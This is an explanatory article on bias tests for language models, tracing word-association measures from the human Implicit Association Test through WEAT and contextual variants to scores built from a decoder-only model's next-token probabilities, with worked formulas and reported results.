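# Measuring word associations in decoder-only language models with next-token probabilities

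## Association tests for people, word vectors and language models

A word-association test for a language model measures how strongly the model links one group of words with another, such as flower names with pleasant words or men's names with words about careers. Researchers mostly use these tests to look for stereotypes, since a model that links one group's names to unpleasant words might also write about those people, or rate them, less favourably. The tests derive from one that psychologists built for people. The best-known versions for machines compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots, read text from left to right and output a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers can therefore test associations more directly by writing a short prompt and looking up the probability the model assigns to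 each word as the continuation.

### Sorting speed in people

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers association from the speed at which people sort words. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) gave students two response keys. Each student practised sorting flower names to one key and insect names to the other, then pleasant and unpleasant words, and then did both tasks at once, with flowers and pleasant words sharing a key. The flower and insect keys then swapped places and the student repeated the combined task. The 32 students were on average about 167 milliseconds slower when insects shared the key with pleasant words. Measured on the logarithm of the times, the gap was 1.35 standard deviations (d = 1.35), where 0.8 counts as large. In a test using first names typical of Black and White Americans, 26 White students responded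 179 milliseconds slower when Black names shared the key with pleasant words. Researchers have long disputed how much such delays reveal about behaviour. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint study by researchers on different sides of the dispute, tested 2,114 White Americans. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. A model score that agrees with the IAT therefore agrees with a measure that only modestly predicts human behaviour.

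### WEAT: the same design with word vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the IAT to word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. The paper's main set of vectors, GloVe, was computed from 840 billion tokens of web text and has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms. The paper compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses this cosine in place of the IAT's reaction times.

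The test needs four sets of words. X and Y are the target words, the two things under comparison, and the two sets have equal size. A and B are the attribute words, which stand for the two qualities. In the flower test X holds 25 flowers (aster, tulip, daffodil), Y holds 25 insects (flea, wasp, maggot), A holds 25 pleasant words (caress, freedom, sunrise) and B holds 25 unpleasant ones (abuse, filth, poison). The sets are there because most words have several meanings, which makes any single pair of words a noisy measurement. For each target word w the test computes an association:

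$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

For "tulip", this is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant words. A positive value means that "tulip" lies closer to the pleasant set. The effect size then takes the mean association of the flowers, subtracts the mean association of the insects, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the associations over all the target words:

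$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\text{SD}_{X \cup Y}}$$

As an invented example, suppose two flowers have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and two insects have −0.02 and −0.04. The group means are 0.05 and −0.03, so they differ by 0.08. The standard deviation over all four words is about 0.041, which gives d ≈ 1.94. Dividing every association by ten shrinks the difference and the standard deviation by the same factor, so d is still 1.94. So d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, regardless of whether the underlying cosines differ by a lot or a little. With sets of equal size, d always lies between −2 and 2, and it reaches either limit only when all the flowers share one value and all the insects share another.

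A permutation test supplies the p-value. The test statistic is the sum of the flowers' associations minus the sum of the insects' (s(x) is short for s(x,A,B)):

$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) \;-\; \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

The null hypothesis is that flowers and insects do not differ in their relative closeness to A and B. Under this hypothesis, the labels "flower" and "insect" are arbitrary, so the test pools all the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The one-sided p-value is the share of splits whose statistic exceeds the observed one. (The paper's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words.) With eight words in each half, there are 12,870 splits, and a computer can try them all. With 25 in each half, there are over a hundred trillion, so in practice the test uses a random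 sample of them.

On the flower test, Caliskan and colleagues obtained d = 1.50 with p below 10⁻⁷. For European American against African American first names, with the same kind of pleasant and unpleasant words, they obtained d = 1.41 with p below 10⁻⁸. All ten of their tests came out in the direction that human studies would predict. They rightly warned against treating these figures as equivalent to the human ones, because the standard deviation in an IAT is calculated across people, while WEAT has no test subjects and calculates it across words.

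The name test was also less robust than the flower test. Some African American names from the original IAT were too rare in the web text to use, so the researchers dropped them, along with an equal number of European American names chosen at random. When they repeated the tests with word2vec vectors, which were trained on a smaller collection of news articles, the flower result held at 1.54 but the name result fell to 0.58.

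### One word, many vectors

WEAT assumes that each word has one vector. This is true in GloVe, but that vector combines all of the word's uses, so "Will" the man and "will" the verb are mixed together wherever capitalization doesn't distinguish them. Later language models such as ELMo, BERT and the GPT family compute a new vector each time a word occurs, and that vector depends on the surrounding text. For example, "rose" has different vectors after "she picked a" and after "prices". The cosine between "rose" and "pleasure" therefore varies with context, and s(w,A,B) has no single value until someone chooses which occurrences to use.

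*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which holds the context fixed by putting each word into a few nearly empty sentences, such as "This is Katie." or "Adam is there." It takes one vector for each whole sentence and runs the WEAT formulas on those vectors. On GPT, the decoder-only predecessor of GPT-2, the flower test gave d = 0.81 and the name test a non-significant 0.19. GPT also gave inconsistent results on two nearly identical contrasts, with a p-value of 0.89 for maths against arts and 10⁻⁴ for science against arts. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can show the presence of a bias but not its absence. They suspected that the sentences carried more meaning than intended, and that cosine might be a poor measure of similarity in these models. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases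 in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the fixed sentences but used only the vector at the word's own position, to reduce interference from the rest of the sentence.

Both methods still rest on a handful of contexts that a researcher made up. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, went the other way and let the context vary as it does in ordinary writing. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works like this:

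1. Collect real sentences that contain each target and attribute word. Guo and Caliskan drew them from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the model and save the vector at the word's position. If the model splits the word into pieces, use the vector of the last piece, which in a left-to-right model is the only one computed after the whole word has gone by.
3. For every word in X, Y, A and B, pick one of its saved vectors at random. Each word now has exactly one vector, so WEAT applies. Compute its effect size, ES₁.
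4. Repeat the draw N times, with N = 10,000, to get ES₁ to ES_N.

Even a small test, with five words per set and two sentences per word, has 2²⁰ possible draws, a little over a million. Step 4 produces a distribution of effect sizes, and its spread shows how much the same association varies from one context to another.

To boil the distribution down to one number, CEAT borrows a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines the results of separate studies. A fixed-effects model would assume that every draw estimates one true effect and misses it only by chance. A random-effects model allows the true effect itself to differ from draw to draw, which suits a case where the context really does change the vectors. The combined effect size (CES) is a weighted mean:

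$$CES = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, ES_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here V_i is the variance within draw i, for which CEAT uses the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d, and σ²_between is the variance of the true effect across draws. To estimate σ²_between, CEAT adds up how far the individual effect sizes are from their weighted mean and counts only the excess over what the within-draw variances would produce. If there is no excess, the term is zero. Draws with a larger V_i get less weight, but when the effect varies greatly with context, σ²_between is much larger than the V_i, so the weights are nearly equal and the CES is close to a plain average.

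The table lists some of the CEAT results, which come from randomly sampled contexts, alongside the earlier figures for people and for GloVe. All entries are effect sizes.

| Test | People (IAT) | GloVe (WEAT) | ELMo (CEAT) | BERT (CEAT) | GPT (CEAT) | GPT-2 (CEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
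| European American/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Guo and Caliskan interpret the last column as a sign that GPT-2 is the least biased of the four models, and they connect this with how strongly its vectors vary with context. This may partly explain the results, but the second row, taken at face value, would mean that GPT-2 links pleasantness slightly more with weapons than with violins and flutes, which is hard to believe of a model trained on ordinary web text. A failure of the measurement seems at least as likely, and May and colleagues had already raised doubts about cosine similarity.

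The p-values that come with these numbers deserve little weight, because they shrink as the number of draws grows, and the researcher chooses that number. Most are below 10⁻³⁰. GPT-2's combined effect size for maths against arts is −0.01, which is practically zero, yet it is significant at N = 10,000. At N = 1,000, that result and four others are no longer significant, although no effect size changes by as much as 0.1. The effect sizes do reproduce. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) reports 0.6465 for BERT on the flower test, and Guo and Caliskan's own run with a fixed set of sentences gave 0.64.

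### What a decoder-only model outputs

All of these tests look at vectors from inside the model. A decoder-only model also has an output, and the output is about words.

The model works on tokens. A token is a unit of the model's vocabulary, either a whole word or a piece of one, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. Given a prompt, the model turns its tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. The final step takes the vector at the last position and computes from it one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function converts the whole list into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

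$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the entire vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Together they form the next-token distribution.

Suppose the prompt is "Roses are" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only four tokens. The logits here are invented.

| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
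|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 54.6 | 0.696 |
| lovely | 3 | 20.1 | 0.256 |
| dead | 1 | 2.7 | 0.035 |
| ugly | 0 | 1.0 | 0.013 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The logit for "lovely" is three points higher than the logit for "ugly", so "lovely" is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Adding 100 to all four logits would not change the last column. In a real vocabulary, the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens must sum to one, so a sensible continuation can have a probability well under one per cent.

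A program writes text by picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the prompt and running the model again. An association test can skip these steps because it only needs the probabilities of "lovely" and "ugly" after "Roses are" and after "Wasps are". The test involves no random sampling, so the same model and prompt give the same probabilities each time, apart from rounding.

Reading the next-token distribution in this way is the alternative to vector comparison examined here. It has a precedent in BERT, which learned to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of bias tests, describes a score by Kurita and colleagues that takes the probabilities BERT assigns to words in the blank and leaves its vectors alone. For decoder-only models, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, keep the WEAT formulas and change what goes into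 them. They insert a target word t into a short prompt, read off the model's scores for the attribute words as continuations, and apply softmax to those scores alone, so that the attribute words' probabilities add up to one. Writing p(a,t) for the result, the association becomes

$$s(t,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} p(a,t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} p(b,t)$$

and the effect size d has the same form as before. The lookup is simple as long as each attribute word is a single token; a word that the model splits into pieces has no one entry in the distribution and takes extra steps to score.

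## Cosine similarity and next-token probability compared

Hodel and colleagues replaced the cosines in the WEAT formulas with next-token probabilities, which also changed what the formulas measure. Cosine similarity is high for words that appear in similar contexts, while next-token probability is high for a word that tends to come next. Many pairs of words score high on one measure and low on the other.

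### Similar surroundings and direct succession

The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Swapping u and v changes nothing, so "tulip" is exactly as close to "pleasure" as "pleasure" is to "tulip".

A next-token probability has a direction. In the simplest case, someone counting words in a text by hand would estimate the probability of b after a as the share of a's occurrences with b right behind them:

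$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{count}(a\,b)}{\text{count}(a)}$$

The probability that "of" comes right after "behalf" is the count of "behalf of" divided by the count of "behalf", which is close to 1. The reverse probability is the count of "of behalf" divided by the count of "of", which is close to 0. A decoder-only model also estimates the probability of the next token, but it conditions on the whole prompt.

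Three kinds of word pair show how far the measures can come apart. These are arguments from the definitions, without measured values.

"Plumber" and "electrician" can fill the same slot in a sentence, such as "We called the ___", so their cosine similarity should be high. After "The plumber", however, likely next words are "said", "came" or "was", and "electrician" is very unlikely. It becomes likely only if the prompt sets up a list of trades.

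Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" also appear in similar contexts (water, weather, drinks), so their cosine similarity is high. This is a problem for a test that contrasts pleasant and unpleasant words, because that contrast may be a small part of what the vectors encode. With a suitable prompt, next-token probabilities can easily separate antonyms. For example, "cold" should be much more probable than "hot" after "The ice felt very".

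"Salt" and "pepper" should score high on both measures. Their cosine similarity is high because both are seasonings. The probability of "pepper" after "salt and" is high because "salt and pepper" is a fixed phrase, and the probability of "salt" after "pepper and" should be lower. Fixed phrases can interfere with a bias test. For example, "Ebony" is on WEAT's list of African American names, and a model is likely to continue a prompt ending in "Ebony and" with "ivory", which has nothing to do with attitudes to people called Ebony.

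Direction also makes probability scores harder to compare with human judgements, because people give a single relatedness rating for each pair of words. Hodel and colleagues therefore had to put each pair into the prompt in both orders and average the two results before comparing their scores with 353 such ratings.

### Pointwise mutual information

The two measures have a common ancestor in pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word w and a context c it is

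$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The right-hand form divides the word's probability in this context by its prior, which is its probability in general. Suppose "good" has a probability of 2% both after "Roses are" and in general, while "fragrant" has a probability of 1% after "Roses are" and 0.01% in general. "Good" has the higher raw probability, but its ratio is 1, so its PMI is 0. "Fragrant" has a ratio of 100 and a PMI of about 4.6, which is higher because only "fragrant" is specifically related to roses.

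Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that word2vec's main training method approximates this quantity. The method gives every word two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. For each word–neighbour pair in the text, it makes k fake pairs by combining the word with randomly drawn words. Training adjusts the vectors so that their dot product predicts whether a pair is real.

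The best possible prediction follows from counting. Write #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the totals of each member, and |D| for the number of pairs in the text. Random drawing produces about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| fake copies of the pair. The odds that a given copy is real are the real count divided by the fake count, and in this method the dot product stands for the logarithm of those odds:

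$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently. In Levy and Goldberg's runs on Wikipedia, training ended 6% to 39% away from the optimum, depending on the settings.

WEAT's main vectors came from GloVe, which has a looser connection to PMI. *Why So Down?* (2019) explains that GloVe approximates the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, with a separate adjustable term for each word. If those terms account for how common the words are, the vectors approximate PMI up to a constant. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) groups GloVe with word2vec as a PMI-related method.

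WEAT discards the neighbour vectors and takes the cosine between two word vectors, rather than the dot product in this equation. Each word vector summarises the word's PMI with every possible neighbour, so the cosine compares two words across all their neighbours. "Plumber" and "electrician" can have nearly the same PMI values without ever appearing near each other.

A next-token probability divided by its prior is closer to what WEAT measured than a raw probability is, because both cancel out the word's frequency. Levy and Goldberg show that another way of training word vectors, noise-contrastive estimation, approximates log P(w|c) without dividing by the prior. They also cite comparisons in which PMI gave some of the best results on word-similarity tasks. Even after dividing by the prior, the probability measures the association between one word and one context, whereas the cosine compares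 two words' associations across many contexts. The ratio also still depends on word order, because "salt and pepper" and "pepper and salt" have different counts.

### Crowded vectors in decoder-only models

The PMI account explains why cosine similarity worked well for word2vec and GloVe. In a decoder-only model, the vector at the last position of a prompt is used to compute the scores for the next token, so in layers near the output, two words have similar vectors if similar tokens are likely to follow them. In GloVe, similarity also depended on the words that came before.

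The vectors are also anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others. If they were spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random words would be zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost 1 in layer 12, the last.

A few entries can account for most of a high cosine similarity between two vectors. For example, the invented vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, but without the first entry it would be 0. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how much each entry contributes to the average cosine in BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. In one layer, a single entry out of 768 contributed 88% of the average.

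It is less clear how widespread the problem is among later models. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found crowding in all four sizes of GPT-2 and in the larger GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but much less in Llama 2. By contrast, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) found cosines above 0.90 between the tokens of an example sentence in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, while the two larger versions looked evenly spread. One paper compared the vectors passed between layers, and the other compared output vectors. Cosine results from GPT-2 small, whether good or bad, may not carry over to a current model.

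Crowding wouldn't matter if it shrank every cosine difference by the same factor, because the effect size d divides such a factor out. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, give a formula that helps to show where the risk lies. Let â be the average of the vectors in A after scaling each to length one, and b̂ the same for B. The association of a target word t is then

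$$s(t,A,B) = \cos(t,\ \hat a - \hat b)\;\|\hat a - \hat b\|$$

The largest possible association for a word is the distance between â and b̂. This distance differs between models, so raw associations are not comparable across them. In a crowded model, â and b̂ nearly coincide, so all the associations are tiny, and d magnifies the remaining differences, including any unrelated to meaning.

Schröder and colleagues also prove that d can be zero even when individual words have clear associations. If each group contains one word that leans towards A and another that leans equally towards B, the group means are equal, so d is zero. This weakness comes from the formula for d, so a version that uses probabilities has it too.

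Left-only context adds a further difficulty. In "The bank of the river", GPT-2 computes the vector at "bank" before it has processed "river", so that vector, unlike BERT's, cannot reflect which kind of bank it is. One-directional context may also make the crowding worse. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) compared 1,000 random words and found far higher cosines in GPT-2 and XLNet, which it classes as one-directional, than in BERT and ELECTRA. This is only suggestive, because the comparison covers just four models and they differ in other ways too.

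A researcher who uses cosine similarity must also choose which position to take the vector from, and the result can change with that choice. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, an early study by Tan and Celis that included GPT and GPT-2, ran up to 92 tests per model on three kinds of vector: the word on its own, the whole sentence, and the word's position within the sentence. One test compared European American with African American names on words about competence. In the smaller GPT-2, the effect size d was 1.21 for the word alone, −0.30 for the sentence and −0.81 at the word's position. Across the six contextual models, 93 comparisons were significant for the sentence or for the word's position, but only 35 of those were significant for both.

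Tan and Celis found significant stereotypical associations in 58% of tests on GloVe, 35% on GPT, 32% on the smaller GPT-2 and 23% on the larger one. They cautiously suggested that bigger models might encode less bias. But given what is now known about cosine similarity in these models, the measure may simply have detected less of whatever bias was there.

### Whitening the vectors first

If crowding is the fault, a researcher can try to undo it before running the test. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, did this with whitening, a standard statistical transformation. From up to 100,000 samples per model they estimated the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then replaced every vector x with

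$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors share. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the variation is equal in every direction. The version used, ZCA whitening, does this while moving the vectors as little as possible.

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models: GloVe, word2vec, BERT, its variant RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads sentence vectors apart. GPT-2 was the only decoder-only model. For the models that compute vectors in context, they averaged each word's last-layer vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences.

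The average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors was 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Whitening reduced the average to 0.001 and raised cosine's rank correlation with human similarity ratings for 353 word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62. The table gives the effect sizes before and after whitening for three of the models.

| Test | GloVe | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.17 → 1.18 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0.25 → 1.13 |
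| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.30 → 1.16 | 0.34 → 1.11 | −0.87 → 1.05 |
| European/African American names (32 each), pleasant/unpleasant | 0.95 → 0.24 | 0.55 → −0.30 | 1.24 → 0.57 |
| The same with 16 other names each | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.19 → 0.31 | 0.94 → −0.33 |
| The same 16 names, shorter attribute lists | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.18 → 0.41 | 0.91 → −0.27 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.72 → 1.63 | 0.99 → 1.21 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
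| Maths/arts, male/female words | 1.28 → 1.27 | 1.54 → 1.51 | −0.58 → 0.69 |
| Science/arts, male/female words | 1.09 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 1.15 | −0.54 → 0.81 |
| Mental/physical illness, temporary/permanent | 1.30 → 1.08 | 0.92 → 0.83 | −0.01 → 1.55 |
| Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.75 → 0.39 | 1.45 → 1.00 | 1.25 → 1.15 |

The first two rows serve as a check on the method because their correct results are hardly in doubt. GPT-2 failed this check badly before whitening and passed it afterwards. This makes it more likely that the odd negative result for instruments and weapons in Guo and Caliskan's CEAT run was also caused by the measurement method.

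The name tests are harder to interpret because they have no obvious right answer to check against. GPT-2's apparent preference for European American names shrank by half on one list and lost significance on the other. Across all seven models, 12 results stopped being significant, eight of them in the name tests. Ono and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One possibility is that some African American names are rare. If a dominant direction partly reflects how common a word is, whitening would reduce the part of the gap due to rarity.

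Whitening changed the significance of 22 of the 70 combinations of model and test: 12 results lost significance and 10 gained it. Crowding alone doesn't predict which models change. RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had one change in ten tests, and word2vec, with 0.059, had three. Whitening can also make results worse. In the RoBERTa version with extra training, the instruments and weapons result fell from 1.47 to 0.15, so a model that had passed the check now failed it. Ono and colleagues' recommendation to report whitened results alongside the originals seems right, but they did not test whether whitened scores predict the text a model generates.

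### What the hidden vectors still hold

Cosine similarity has a practical advantage over next-token probability because WEAT and CEAT need no prompt, while a probability score always depends on a prompt that someone has to write.

Nor do cosine's failures mean that the information is missing from the vectors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. They gave 13 decoder-only models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, prompts asking which of two words or phrases was more positive. From each prompt they took the vectors of the two options, h₁ and h₂, using the last token if an option had several. The probe learns one list of weights θ and predicts

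$$\log \frac{P(\text{option 1 preferred})}{P(\text{option 2 preferred})} = \theta \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

The training pairs were moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and larger and smaller numbers. For seven models the correct label was the model's own answer, and for the other six it was the human classification. On held-out pairs, the probe was on average 4.4 percentage points more accurate than WEAT's cosine rule. Its error rate was about 12%, compared with 16% for the cosine rule, a relative reduction of 27%.

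By those figures, cosine was still right about 84% of the time, in models much larger than GPT-2. The probe's lead was greatest on numbers, at 7.9 points. Fixed sets suit that task poorly because six is larger than one but smaller than ten. When Tang and colleagues trained on one task and tested on another, as a bias test has to do, the probe reached 93% and cosine 91%. Accuracy depended more on the layer than on the method. Layers between 30% and 60% of the way through the model averaged 95%, against 84% for the rest, so the common practice of using last-layer vectors probably puts cosine at a disadvantage.

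The probe can also give a result when a chat model declines to answer. Mistral declined to answer whether African or European countries were more positive, but the probes rated the European country as more positive in 65.6% of pairs. However, a probe can detect information that has little effect on the model's output, whereas next-token probabilities are by definition used to generate that output.

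## Turning an association test into a prompt

To fill WEAT's table of target and attribute words with next-token probabilities, a researcher needs a template, a fixed prompt with a gap. The cue is the word that goes into the gap, and the candidates are the continuations whose probabilities the researcher looks up.

### The procedure

For the flower test, the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the cues and the candidates. Here the cues are WEAT's 50 flowers and insects, and the candidates are its 50 pleasant and unpleasant words.
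2. Write a template that stops exactly where a candidate would begin. For single words, Hodel and colleagues use "These words are associated: [TARGET] and", with the cue in place of [TARGET].
3. Insert one cue, such as "tulip", and run the model once. A single run covers all the candidates that are single tokens.
4. Look up each candidate's probability and, as Hodel and colleagues do, rescale the results so that they sum to one.
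5. Enter the 50 numbers in the row for "tulip" and move on to the next cue. After 50 runs the table has 2,500 entries.
6. Compute each row's association (pleasant average minus unpleasant average) and then d, as in WEAT.

A miniature version with invented probabilities looks like this:

| Cue | love | health | filth | poison | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulip | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
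| rose | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| wasp | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| flea | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.25 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.225. The standard deviation over the four associations is about 0.24, so d is about 1.97.

### Which word goes in the prompt

A prompt has to put one of the two words first, whereas cosine similarity doesn't depend on their order. In RPAM, the method of Hodel and colleagues, the target word is the cue and the attribute words are the candidates for the next word. A test of names would therefore start from a name and look up the probability of "joy" or "agony".

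Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, start from a description and look up names. Their method alters a model's weights to change its gender bias, and they needed a score to pick out the most balanced of the altered versions. They had GPT-4o write 500 sentences based on stereotypes, such as "My friend, [NAME], loves taking care of babies." A decoder-only model cannot use words that come after the gap, so they rearranged each sentence to put the name last: "The person, who loves taking care of babies, has the first name". They then added up the probabilities of the female names and of the male names. For the female total after text t, the formula is

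$$P_t(F) = \sum_{N} P_t(N)\,P(F \mid N)$$

The sum covers the names that the model stores as one token. P_t(N) is the probability of name N after the text, and P(F|N) is the share of people with that name who are female, according to government records from four English-speaking countries. For example, 37.3% of Skyler's probability counts toward the female total and 62.7% toward the male total.

The sum of the two totals also shows whether the template worked. If the sum is 0.6, then 60% of the model's probability went to names on the list. If it is 0.01, the split between male and female names is based on only 1% of the probability. RPAM's rescaled probabilities always sum to one, so they hide this problem. Researchers who use them would benefit from recording the raw total too.

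The better direction depends partly on what the model will be used for. A model writing a reference for someone called Lakisha starts from the name, whereas a model inventing a character for a story about a nurse starts from the description. Using names as cues is also more practical, because a cue can be any length but a candidate is easy to score only if it is a single token. GPT-2 splits only about 5% of WEAT's attribute words into multiple tokens, but it splits many names, and Drechsel and Herbold had to leave those names out.

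Grammar sometimes determines which word can be the cue and which the candidate. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, tested whether GPT models link objects with the right rooms, and actions such as reading or eating with the right objects. They wrote templates in both directions for objects and rooms, but found no easy template with the object as the cue and the action as the candidate.

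### Bayes' rule and the two directions

If a model's probabilities for pairs of words came from one joint distribution, both directions would carry the same information about how strongly two words are linked. For a target word t and an attribute word a, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(t)} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{P(a \mid t)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(t \mid a)}{P(t)}$$

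The raw probabilities P(a|t) and P(t|a) can be very different, but each divided by its prior gives the same number. The logarithm of that number is the PMI of the pair. In a comparison of two targets x and y on two attributes a and b, the priors cancel without any correction:

$$\frac{P(a \mid x)\,/\,P(b \mid x)}{P(a \mid y)\,/\,P(b \mid y)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)\,/\,P(y \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)\,/\,P(y \mid b)}$$

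Suppose that 100 word pairs break down as follows (the counts are invented):

| | joy | pain |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 72 | 18 |
| wasp | 2 | 8 |

With "rose", "joy" is 4 times as likely as "pain". With "wasp", "joy" is a quarter as likely as "pain", so the two odds differ by a factor of 16. In the other direction, "rose" is 36 times as likely as "wasp" with "joy" and 2.25 times as likely with "pain", which is again a factor of 16. However, the raw probabilities alone would be misleading in this direction, because "rose" is more likely with both words simply because it is more common. RPAM's association is a difference between probabilities rather than a ratio of odds, so its size can depend on the direction even here, although its sign cannot when there are only two targets and two attributes.

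A decoder-only model defines a consistent joint distribution over strings of text. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the probabilities of each word given the words before it uniquely define the probability of the whole sequence. This does not determine how the two directions of an association test relate, because "rose and joy" and "joy and rose" are different strings. Applied to the template "[TARGET] and", Bayes' rule gives the probability that "rose" came first given that "joy" came second, whereas the reversed prompt gives the probability that "rose" comes second given that "joy" came first. These two probabilities can take any values without making the joint distribution inconsistent. RPAM's template and the one in *GRADIEND* also use different wording, so their strings differ in more than word order.

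The way models learn can widen the gap. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when prompted with B, a failure called the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B but not from B to A, so the reverse probability stays no better than a random guess. Some training methods fix the failure, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained in these ways store the two directions separately rather than as one fact. This work concerns specific facts, which may appear in only one order in the training data. Common words such as "rose" and "love" appear in both orders, so the problem is probably milder for them.

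Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule. One of their items compares the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". They computed these probabilities with and without a preceding sentence about preferring to read social observers, then computed the probability of that sentence after each author had been named as the favourite. Under Bayes' rule, the shift in the log odds of the two authors should equal the log of the ratio of the sentence's two probabilities.

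Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the actual and the predicted shift was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. The fitted slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48, where perfect agreement would give 1. The two shifts had the same sign in 64% to 76% of cases, so even in the best model, the two directions led to opposite conclusions about a quarter of the time. Larger models did better, and the largest tested had about 15 billion parameters, so current models may be more consistent. The items were phrases and sentences, and results may differ for pairs of single words.

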